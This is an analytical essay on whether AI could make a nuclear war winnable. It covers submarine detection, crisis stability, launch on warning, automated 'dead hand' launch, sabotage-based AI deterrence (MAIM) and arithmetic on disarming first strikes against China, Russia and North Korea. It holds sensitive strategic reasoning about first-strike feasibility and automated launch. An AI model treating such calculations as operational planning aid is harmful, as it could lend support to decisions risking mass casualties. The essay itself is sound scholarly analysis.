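Nobody can prove that an unforeseen method of finding submarines doesn't exist, but any method would need something to travel from the submarine to a sensor, and physicists know a great deal about what can. The most exotic candidate is the neutrino, a particle that a submarine's reactor emits in huge numbers. Neutrinos pass almost unhindered through the sea, but also through detectors. If we scale from the detectors near the Daya Bay power station in China, about 11,000 tonnes of detector would pick up roughly ten neutrinos a day from a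 150-megawatt reactor 10 kilometres away. Watching 30 million square kilometres at that range would take about 95,000 such detectors. AI might design a better detector, but it can't make neutrinos interact with matter more often.

In 2003 the physicist Hirotaka Sugawara and colleagues calculated that an extremely energetic beam of neutrinos could pass through the Earth and disable a nuclear bomb on the other side by melting or partly detonating it. The accelerator would be about 1,000 kilometres around and use some 50 gigawatts of power, and its owner would have to know where the bomb was.

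A surprise in mathematics is more plausible, because it doesn't require building anything and AI is already very good at mathematics. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, and kept it secret for years before others published it. An AI that secretly broke an enemy's codes might read the enemy's patrol schedules or forge its messages. The defender can also protect against this with an old method, a code that uses each random key only once. No amount of intelligence can break such a code as long as the keys stay secret, and a submarine can take a supply of keys to sea.

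So the possibility of an unforeseen discovery deserves some weight, and more if research moves faster or one side stays ahead longer. A single discovery that exposed submarines might be enough against Britain, which has one missile submarine at sea at a time. Against Russia, the attacker would also need a discovery that exposed missile trucks in forests.

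## What fear of a disarming strike does before any strike is possible

AI could make a nuclear rivalry much less stable without making a war winnable. An attacker that could destroy 70 per cent of its rival's weapons would still face catastrophic retaliation if it struck. But the rival can't be sure the figure is 70 and not 97, so it has to plan for 97. Some of the precautions it might take are themselves dangerous.

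Crisis stability is the absence of pressure on either side to strike first when war seems near. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, points out that war can still happen in a stable situation, but it would start because a government chose it, not because a government that wanted peace feared being hit first.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

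The economist Thomas Schelling used a burglary to explain the problem. A homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and knows the other is thinking the same about him. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The table applies it to two nuclear states and shows the average harm to one of them, for three different chances that a first strike disarms its victim. A full nuclear attack counts as 100 units of harm. A first strike either disarms the other side and prevents any retaliation, or fails and brings full retaliation. If both sides decide to strike, each has an even chance of striking first.

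| This state | Its rival | 10% chance | 50% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits | Strikes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Strikes | Waits | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Strikes | Strikes | 95 | 75 | 70 |
| Striking does less harm if the chance of a rival attack is above | | 95% | 67% | 57% |

In every column of the table, both states should wait if each trusts the other to wait, but the columns differ in how much suspicion would justify striking first. A leader who thinks the rival is 60 per cent likely to attack should still wait if a first strike has an even chance of working, but should strike if its chance of working rises to 60 per cent. Few leaders would be that suspicious at the start of a crisis, but one side's suspicion can increase the other's. Both face the same table, so any sign that the rival has become more frightened is a reason to expect it to attack.

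Real nuclear rivals are less evenly matched. China has no prospect of disarming the United States, so striking first would do little to protect it. China would gain more from making sure it could launch its missiles before they were destroyed, so launch on warning is the more likely response.

Suppose that a policy of launching on warning carries a 2 per cent risk in each crisis of firing on a false alarm, but removes any temptation for the rival to attack. Without the policy, the rival would attack in 1 per cent of crises if it had a 10 per cent chance of success, and in 3 per cent if it had a 30 per cent chance. Launching on warning therefore doubles the risk of war, from 1 to 2 per cent, if the rival's chance of success is 10 per cent, but looks safer if that chance is 30 per cent. If the state fears an attack that the rival would never have made, the policy adds a 2 per cent risk in each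 crisis with no benefit, which adds up to about 18 per cent over ten crises.

War games offer some evidence that people behave this way. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who had found a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system exploited it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups able to exploit such a weakness launched a nuclear attack. Players don't risk losing real cities, so the share would presumably be lower in a real crisis.

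Software can also add to the fear of a disarming strike. The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, and gave it mostly data that confirmed what Soviet officials already believed about American aggression. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, though no American attack was coming.

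### Building more and hiding less patiently

The simplest response to doubts about a second strike is to build more weapons. China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and now has more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), though analysts disagree about why it expanded its arsenal.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, describes China's strategy as "assured retaliation" and thinks China may simply want to be able to survive a first strike and respond in proportion. The new silos fit this explanation. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, gives a more political explanation in a review summarised by Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. He writes that Chinese leaders believed looking weak was inviting American assertiveness, and wanted to undermine American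 confidence in general. China's smaller warheads are harder to explain by fear of a first strike. The Pentagon now estimates their yield at less than 10 kilotons, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that earlier Pentagon reports linked such weapons to controlling escalation in a limited nuclear conflict.

China's government says that little has changed. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that an official white paper from November 2025 promises to keep the arsenal "at the minimum level required for national security" and never to use nuclear weapons first. The promise could be sincere even as the arsenal grows, because a country needs more weapons to be sure that some survive as the other side gets better at destroying them. Zhao adds that many senior Chinese officials don't know their own government's nuclear strategy, so outsiders have good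 reason to be modest about how well they understand it. The build-up shows only how a state may react to feeling vulnerable, since a lead in AI did not prompt it.

Treaties used to limit this kind of competition between the United States and Russia. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year after it expired in February 2026, but Donald Trump ignored the offer and wanted a treaty that included China, which refused. AI had little to do with any of this. But without limits or inspections, each side has to guess how many extra warheads the other is loading onto its missiles, and cautious planners will guess high.

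A worried state can also keep its weapons readier to fire. According to American intelligence reports, some of China's land-based missiles go on heightened readiness during exercises, and American officials have suggested privately that Chinese submarines may carry nuclear-armed missiles on patrol. Kristensen (2026) relies partly on these claims to estimate that China has about 34 warheads on missiles, and calls the estimate very uncertain. If China mounted more of its stored warheads, a surprise attack on the storage sites would be less useful, but more warheads could be launched on a mistaken order.

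### Blinding the satellites

If satellites can track a country's mobile launchers, that country has an obvious reason to attack the satellites. Schwartz and Horowitz list a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon among the systems Russia is developing. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, though it denies any plan to place them there. Such a weapon would also disable communications satellites, which may be its main target, so its development is only weak evidence that Russia fears for its launchers.

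A defender would want to blind American satellites early in a crisis, before its mobile launchers left their garrisons. But if several satellites failed at once, including some that watch for missile launches, the United States might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun, even if the defender had only meant to hide its launchers.

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) writes that AI makes moving targets, including satellites, submarines, missiles and leaders, easier to track and destroy. Bracken expects no advantage to last long, because each improvement leads to a counter. Such brief advantages make a winnable war less likely, but they could also repeatedly leave one side or the other feeling exposed for short periods.

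### Handing the launch decision to a machine

A state that fears for its leaders can arrange for others to retaliate without them. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI-guided assassination drones might lead the United States to spread launch authority beyond the president. They also think more states might build "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals. Such a system would be much riskier than the Soviet Perimeter system, which reportedly left the decision to officers in a bunker, because a broken transmitter could start a nuclear war. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have nevertheless called for an American dead hand, arguing that faster and stealthier weapons leave a president too little time to respond.

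Automation might also make threats more believable. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal. An automated system could carry it out regardless of the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window.

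A survey experiment tested the idea on British respondents. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Respondents first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit one in which Russia would immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. The explicit threat had two forms, one in which Putin would decide whether to fire and one in which an AI system would launch automatically.

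Making the threat explicit had a large effect on the 800 members of the public in the first study. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation had less consistent effects, measured against an explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

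| | Public, September 2023 (800) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of Parliament, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Respondents were less willing to cross it | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by 9 points |
| Accidental use seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

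The second study was a harder test because it no longer told respondents that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Oddly, automation made the politicians more willing to back down but didn't make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved. But 9 per cent of 117 people is only about ten, so this result needs repeating.

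The scenario also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, because an automatic launcher looks the same from outside whether or not it is a bluff. The explicit threats also worked against Russia by making the public keener on military spending and less keen on nuclear disarmament. The experiment therefore gives a government some reason to automate, but not a strong one.

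### Sabotaging a rival's AI

A state that expects a rival's AI to threaten its nuclear forces could try to stop the AI before it can do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes increasingly severe forms of possible sabotage, from cyberattacks and corrupting the rival's models to destroying its data centres or chip supply.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose basing a new kind of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this threat. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Every state would expect this, so none would try.

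The proposal can be read as an attempt to change the rewards for racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a table of payoffs, though it rejects the conclusion. A state that races alone gets 4, and the one that holds back gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. A credible threat of sabotage could make racing alone worth less than the 3 each state gets from mutual restraint. But the paper warns that a race gives the state falling behind a reason to start a preventive war, especially if the leading state can't convincingly promise not to use AI to dominate it.

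The main criticism, made in Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that rivals can't observe each other's progress as reliably as the proposal assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that it is unclear which AI developments would trigger sabotage, and that sabotage might not set a project back by much. If, for example, a rival has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous project in time, and its sabotage then has a 50 per cent chance of working, it has only a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project. A rival that acts on weaker evidence will catch more dangerous projects, but it will also attack some harmless ones in a nuclear-armed country.

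*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn those threats into deterrence. That is a good reason to work on the idea, but it doesn't solve the problem of observation. The threat also works best for a state with secure nuclear forces, because that state can risk the response to its sabotage. A state that already doubts its second-strike capability has the strongest reason to attack a data centre, but it is also the least protected against the response.

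### Bargaining with a first strike

A state with nuclear primacy might get its way without firing anything. Matthew Kroenig, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, argues that a state with the stronger nuclear force would suffer less in a war, so it can take greater risks in a crisis and its opponent is more likely to back down. Goldstein and Salib write that a state whose AI had disabled every rival arsenal could even demand tribute or annex territory.

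History gives these claims only limited support. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used statistics and case studies to examine past nuclear threats, and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. In most of those cases the stronger side was far from having primacy, since the weaker side often had nuclear weapons of its own. States that could not retaliate at all are a better comparison. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, and North Vietnam kept fighting the United States although it had no nuclear weapons. In both cases the threat was hard to believe, because using the bomb would have done the United States enormous political and moral damage. A state with primacy would face much of the same damage if it used nuclear weapons.

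Primacy could still matter more than these cases imply. A threat to destroy a rival's missiles with few civilian deaths would be easier to believe than a threat to destroy its cities. Primacy would also make promises to allies more convincing. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris, and that doubt would shrink if New York were no longer at risk. So primacy would probably help a state defend its allies more than extract tribute.

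A first-strike capability is also hard to bargain with in practice, because a state has to convince its rival that it has one, and the proof may show the rival how to escape. The US Navy could have told Soviet leaders which of their submarines it was following, but the Soviet Navy would then have changed its patrols. The capabilities that depend most on secrecy, such as better software or access to a command network, are therefore the hardest to use as threats, while a fleet of interceptors is easier to display.

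### Why secure states can afford to be careful

Horowitz argues that the less a state trusts its second strike, the more dangerously it is likely to use AI in its nuclear forces. AI can offer faster reactions and longer patrols, but it may be unreliable. A state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack may accept that risk, while one that expects to be able to retaliate has little reason to.

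The American and Russian records fit this argument. The United States decided to keep a crew aboard its B-21 bomber and promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which depends more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker, has been developing the uncrewed Poseidon torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to feel the same temptation.

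Two countries are a small sample, and Horowitz points out that autocrats may also like automation because they distrust their soldiers. Horowitz also accepts that there isn't yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. SIPRI says the extent of AI's use in nuclear command is increasingly uncertain. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear operations were a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

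How much a state relies on AI depends on its trust in the technology as well as its trust in its weapons. A system that detects launches faster could give a leader more time to think and reduce the pressure to fire. But Horowitz expects militaries to overrate a new AI system at first, underrate it after accidents, and finally judge it about right. The worst combination is a frightened state in the early period of overconfidence. If that is right, an attacker that makes its rival feel less secure also makes that rival more likely to hand decisions to software that doesn't work.

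### What could reduce the fear

States could limit the weapons and sensors that threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences by treaty in 1972, and the United States withdrew in 2002. A new agreement might cap interceptors in orbit or keep attack submarines out of the waters where the other side's missile submarines patrol. The leading state would have to give up the most, and the weaker one may not want to make its inferiority permanent. China has consistently rejected talks on reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. States could count interceptors, but not improvements in the software that analyses satellite pictures.

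Statements of principle are easier to agree on than arms control, but a state worried about a disarming strike will care more about what its rivals are building. In November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

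A state that fears a disarming strike might be more reassured by proof. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a second processor that would let others verify what the chip has done and will do. Rival blocs could each supply one such processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also test devices at random. Testing one in a thousand would give them a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered devices.

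That might be enough to reveal a large secret training project, which needs many chips. It is less useful for checking how a state uses a model it already has. Aarne and Petrie accept that even a few compromised chips would allow violations, and a program that finds missile trucks might need only a few. Governments also have a reason to refuse inspection even if they have nothing to hide, because to show a rival that their AI can't find its submarines, they would have to reveal what the AI can do.

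The remedy with the most support is a promise that humans will control nuclear launches. Britain, France and the United States made this commitment in 2022, and China joined the United States in a similar statement in November 2024. Horowitz suggests adding an agreement to share information about accidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. But outsiders can't easily check how much of a command system is automatic, so these promises depend on each government wanting to keep them. The United States gives up little by promising human control, because it can expect most of its submarines at sea to survive an attack. North Korea would give up much more, because a state that fears losing its leaders at the start of a war has the strongest reason to automate its launches and therefore to refuse to sign.

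## How likely a winnable nuclear war is

Nobody seems to have published a probability that AI will make a nuclear war winnable. Some forecasts describe the likelihood in words, but most of them cover only one part of the problem. A few surveys cover other nuclear dangers.

| Who | Date | What they judged | Horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn's workshops | 2017 | Whether AI could upset the foundations of nuclear stability | 2040 | It has significant potential to, but no agreement on how |
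| Bradbury and colleagues | 2020 | Whether the oceans will become transparent | 2050s | Likely or very likely |
| Stefanick | 2025 | Whether missile submarines will stay reliable | 20 years and beyond | Yes |
| Lalwani and Winter-Levy | November 2025 | Whether nuclear deterrence will survive AI | None given | Probably |
| Sanchez | 2026 | Whether a threat to missile submarines will appear | Coming decades | Highly unlikely |
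| Pimpale | June 2026 | Whether a state with a big enough AI lead could build a disarming capability | 2032 to 2038 | Feasible within two to five years |

Only Lalwani and Winter-Levy come close to answering the whole question. In their interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded on 24 November 2025, they said the attacker is at a disadvantage because it has to be nearly certain of destroying submarines, trucks and silos all at once, while the defender can often protect itself with cheap and simple measures. They didn't rule out brief periods when the defender would be vulnerable.

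Their verdict also applies mainly to fairly gradual progress. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, "could really change the calculus". She thinks governments should take this possibility seriously even if they consider it unlikely. Some forecasters have since come to expect very powerful AI much sooner, so this exception matters more now than when she raised it.

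Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. These figures don't put an upper limit on the chance that a nuclear war becomes winnable, because a state could acquire a disarming capability and never use it, and a strike like the one Pimpale describes would kill far fewer than 10 million people.

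The Carnegie Endowment (2025) held three workshops at which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of nuclear use and escalation, partly to find out how much they disagreed and why. They could estimate the probability of each of the eight premises in the same way, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### The record of earlier warnings

Analysts have often warned that one side was about to lose its ability to retaliate. Nitze's warning in 1976 rested on exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study that found the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Within two years the Soviet Union was deploying intercontinental missiles on trucks, so destroying every silo would no longer have been enough.

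Forecasts of China's arsenal have also been wrong. According to Kristensen and Korda, American military intelligence projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it might have over 460 by 2020. The Pentagon estimated the 2020 total in the low 200s. It now expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, but has left an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035 out of its last three annual reports.

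Reassuring assessments have also been wrong. Most outside experts thought Soviet missile submarines were safe at a time when the US Navy was trailing them. The United States also had nuclear superiority for a period early in the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 but did not have a truly survivable force that could hit the United States until the early 1960s, according to Lieber and Press (2023) in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*.

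Suppose that neither superpower has been open to a disarming strike in the 64 years since 1962. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, puts the chance that either will become open to one in the next ten years at 10 ÷ (64 + 1 + 10), or about 13 per cent. The rule uses only the length of the record. The physics of finding submarines should lower the estimate, and the speed of AI progress should raise it. Still, the calculation shows that the next warning isn't safe to ignore just because many earlier ones were false alarms.

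### The model of an American strike on Russia

Some scholars would dispute that the record is unbroken. Lieber and Press concluded in 2006 that the United States was close to nuclear primacy and could conceivably disarm both Russia and China.

Lieber and Press used standard formulas to model a surprise American attack on Russia in peacetime. They assigned the most accurate warheads to the hardest targets and the fastest to the forces that could react soonest. They also assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or cruise missile to every target, because they thought Russia would struggle to detect those approaching. Most of Russia's missile submarines were usually in port, and Lieber and Press assumed its mobile launchers were parked.

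In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every long-range Russian nuclear weapon. The result still held if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, if they were only 70 per cent reliable, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder. Lieber and Press said that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and that they weren't predicting one.

*Open to question* (Podvig, 2006) challenged their picture of Russia's forces. They had emphasised that Russia had 58 per cent fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union in its last days, but the United States had also halved its own. Podvig called it "simply impossible" that Russia's leaders would learn of the attack only when the warheads exploded. Missiles fired from the Pacific, where Russian radar coverage had a gap, could not reach all the targets a first strike would have to destroy.

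Podvig's most important objection concerned mobile launchers. Russia was on course to have as few as 150 land-based missiles, about half of them on trucks. Lieber and Press wrote that these trucks rarely patrolled. Podvig replied that outsiders knew very little about how often they did, and that it was a stretch to assume they never did. If 5 per cent of 75 launchers were away from their garrisons, about four missiles would survive, enough to destroy several cities.

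The model is good evidence that the United States could have destroyed Russia's fixed weapons, but weak evidence that it could have won a nuclear war, because Lieber and Press's scenario placed most of the hardest-to-find targets at known locations. The United States may still have had a chance to win on some days in the early 2000s, if every Russian submarine happened to be in port and every launcher was parked, but American leaders would have had to know which days those were.

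In 2016 Lieber and Press wrote that almost everything they had learned from officials and officers suggested they had understated the improvement in American capabilities. They also accepted that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation.

### What Russia and China did next

Safranchuk (2006) reports in *Beyond MAD* that Russian commentators quickly dismissed the substance of the 2006 argument but speculated about why anyone had published it. Russia later deployed new mobile missiles, brought the Borei submarines into service and rebuilt its network of warning radars. It had begun several of these programmes before 2006, so the article can't have caused those.

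China's response was slower and much larger. In 2006 China had only about 18 missiles that could reach most of the United States, all at fixed sites, with their warheads in storage. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) wrote that American capabilities might put strong pressure on China to expand its forces or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. China is now doing both. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, concludes that China probably wants a secure second strike partly so that the United States can't coerce it, especially over Taiwan.

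This history supports the view that threatened states adapt, but they may adapt too slowly. China didn't start its three big silo fields until about 14 years after Lieber and Press said it could be disarmed. An attacker could have built its whole system in that time if it needed only the two to five years in Pimpale's estimate. China might move faster against a more obvious threat, since it dug most of the silos in about two years once it had decided to build them.

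### How many Chinese missiles would survive

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar and former missile engineer, modelled how well China could have retaliated after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's retaliation was "far from assured" in every case. China seems to have accepted this. It relied partly on the nuclear taboo, and it preferred tight political control over its weapons to making them more survivable.

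Wu calls the underlying idea "first strike uncertainty". China did not need to be sure that it could retaliate, as long as its enemy could not rule out retaliation. Wu adds in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that the uncertainty must be high enough to deter, which leaves open how high that is.

The simple calculation below shows how much the larger force changes the problem. Its figures are illustrative and do not come from Wu's model. It assumes that an American attack destroys 95 per cent of missiles in silos, 90 per cent of parked mobile launchers and 50 per cent of dispersed ones. The 2010 column uses rough numbers for the missiles that could then reach most of the United States. The 2026 column counts China's 23 older silos and assumes that 150 of the new ones hold armed missiles. The calculation excludes submarines.

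| | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed missiles in silos | 20 | 173 |
| Mobile launchers | 12 | 132 |
| Average number surviving a surprise attack | 2 | 22 |
| Average number surviving once launchers disperse | 7 | 75 |
| Chance that none survives a surprise attack | 10% | less than one in a billion |
| Kill rate needed to leave an average of two | 94% | 99.3% |

About ten times as many missiles survive in 2026, even though the attacker is just as effective. The attacker would have to cut its miss rate from about one in 16 to one in 150 to leave an average of two missiles. In the talk *Merits of Uncertainty*, given before outsiders had found the new silo fields, Wu (2019) judged it "highly unlikely" that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. China's expansion since then makes that judgement more plausible.

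However, most of the 22 surviving missiles might have no warheads to carry if a surprise attack also destroyed China's warhead stores. That would leave China mainly with any submarine at sea. Kristensen and Korda think Xi Jinping's purge of military leaders makes him unlikely to hand warheads over to the armed forces in normal times.

The chance of an American success against China is therefore low after a few weeks of crisis, and higher on an ordinary day. *Wargame Report* (Prawdzik, 2023) describes two war games about Taiwan that the Center for a New American Security ran in 2022, in which China's bigger and more varied arsenal was better able to survive. This is only modest evidence that the larger force helps, because the organisers of a war game have to decide in advance how well each side's weapons work.

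### North Korea, Russia and the other pairs

A disarming strike is most plausible against North Korea, with or without AI. If the United States had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of about 60 warheads, the chance that none survived would be about 55 per cent. To have the same chance against 300 warheads, it would need a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one. American missile defences are also meant for an attack of roughly the size North Korea could launch. Lieber and Press argue that threatening to disarm a regional enemy in retaliation is probably the best way to deter it from using nuclear weapons.

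But North Korea can also hit South Korea and Japan with shorter-range missiles, and its ordinary artillery can reach Seoul. Even if the United States lost no cities, an ally's capital could be destroyed. American superiority hasn't given the United States much influence over North Korea either. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, and still struggle to make it act against its will.

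Russia is a much harder target. Rethink Priorities' 2019 paper *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimated that between about 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American attack. Even if only 450 survived, an attacker willing to be hit by ten would have to stop 98 per cent of them. The United States already has an enormous lead over Russia in AI, and there is no sign that this has made Russian submarines easy to find. The size of the lead matters less than whether the AI is good enough to solve the problem.

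Attacking the United States would be harder still. Rethink Priorities estimated that 990 to 1,500 American warheads would survive a Russian strike. Lieber and Press explain that American planners want each part of the force to be able to survive an attack, so that they don't depend on submarines alone, and plan to be able to retaliate without launching on warning. China could become the leader in AI and has the factories to use that lead, but it would have to find American submarines in the open Atlantic and Pacific, with few bases nearby.

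If Russia and China attacked together, China's entire arsenal of about 620 warheads would add only about a third to the number Russia has deployed. A joint attack also wouldn't make the submarines much easier to destroy. Lieber and Press consider such an attack extremely unlikely, because each country would have to trust the other with its most sensitive secrets before taking an enormous gamble.

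India is in a stronger position than Pakistan. South Asian Voices, a security publication, lists India's advantages as more accurate missiles, missile defences, radar satellites and a growing ability to hunt submarines. Pakistan has much weaker satellite coverage and would have to search a far larger country for India's weapons. But even if India destroyed 95 per cent of Pakistan's roughly 170 warheads, eight or nine would survive, and Delhi is only a few hundred kilometres from the border. In April 2026 Pakistan also commissioned the first of eight new submarines. They are not ballistic-missile submarines, but they might one day carry nuclear-armed cruise missiles.

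AI could change this balance if one of the two gained access to a far better model than the other. Neither leads in AI, so that would probably depend on the United States or China. China has long supplied Pakistan with weapons and would have good reason to help it keep up.

### Why multiplying the premises gives the wrong answer

Multiplying the estimated probabilities of the premises to get an overall probability is valid only if each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. People tend instead to judge each premise separately, which can make the overall probability far too low.

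The eight premises reduce to six conditions for this purpose. The attacker must be able to:

- destroy the fixed weapons
- find the submarines
- find the mobile launchers
- stop most of what survives, by disrupting command or intercepting missiles
- know that all this will work
- do it before the defender adapts

Premise 6, the harm an attacker would accept, sets how well it has to do each of these things.

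The conditions are related because a very large lead in AI would help with nearly all of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance of such a lead. With it, each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding. Without it, each has a 30 per cent chance. Within each of these two worlds the conditions are independent. Then:

chance that all six hold = 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.107

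The probability that all six conditions hold is about 11 per cent. Someone who estimated each condition separately would correctly give it an average probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. But multiplying the six estimates together gives about 0.5 per cent, which is roughly 20 times too low. The mistake is to assume that an attacker who can find submarines is no more likely than average to be able to find trucks.

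Nearly all of the 11 per cent comes from the world with the large lead. The other world contributes about 0.06 percentage points, and raising the probability of each condition there from 30 to 40 per cent would add less than 0.3 points to the total. The next table therefore keeps that probability at 30 per cent and changes the two numbers that affect the total most.

| Chance of a very large lead | Each condition 50% likely given the lead | 70% likely | 90% likely |
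|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 5.9% | 27% |

The highest figure is about 180 times the lowest, although none of the inputs is absurd. This explains how well-informed people can agree about today's sonar, satellites and interceptors but reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

Some researchers disagree about how likely a winnable nuclear war is. Pimpale thinks it "fairly likely" that one country will eventually take a lead in AI, but to make a nuclear war winnable, the lead also has to be large and last long enough for the attacker to build and test its weapons.

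Other disagreements are about the columns. Stefanick's and Sanchez's work on submarines gives reason to doubt that even a huge lead would make every condition 90 per cent likely. Geist's argument about deception mainly concerns one condition, the attacker's knowledge. If a large lead made the other five conditions 90 per cent likely but left knowledge at 30 per cent, the total would fall from 11 to 3.6 per cent.

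For an American strike on Russia or China, a reasonable guess is that there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a large and lasting enough lead by 2040, and that each condition would then be 70 to 80 per cent likely on average. Together, these figures give a chance of about 1 to 5 per cent that such a war becomes winnable by then. This estimate is itself a guess, since its inputs are guesses, and anyone who thinks physical limits will stop even very advanced AI from finding submarines should put the chance well below 1 per cent. The chance that a president would order the strike is lower still.

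By the same arithmetic, the estimate should change quickly with new evidence. In the original example, learning that the attacker had met one condition, such as being able to track every enemy submarine, would raise the chance of it meeting all six from 11 to 25 per cent. Learning that it had met three would raise the chance to 64 per cent, because three successes would be very unlikely without a large lead in AI.
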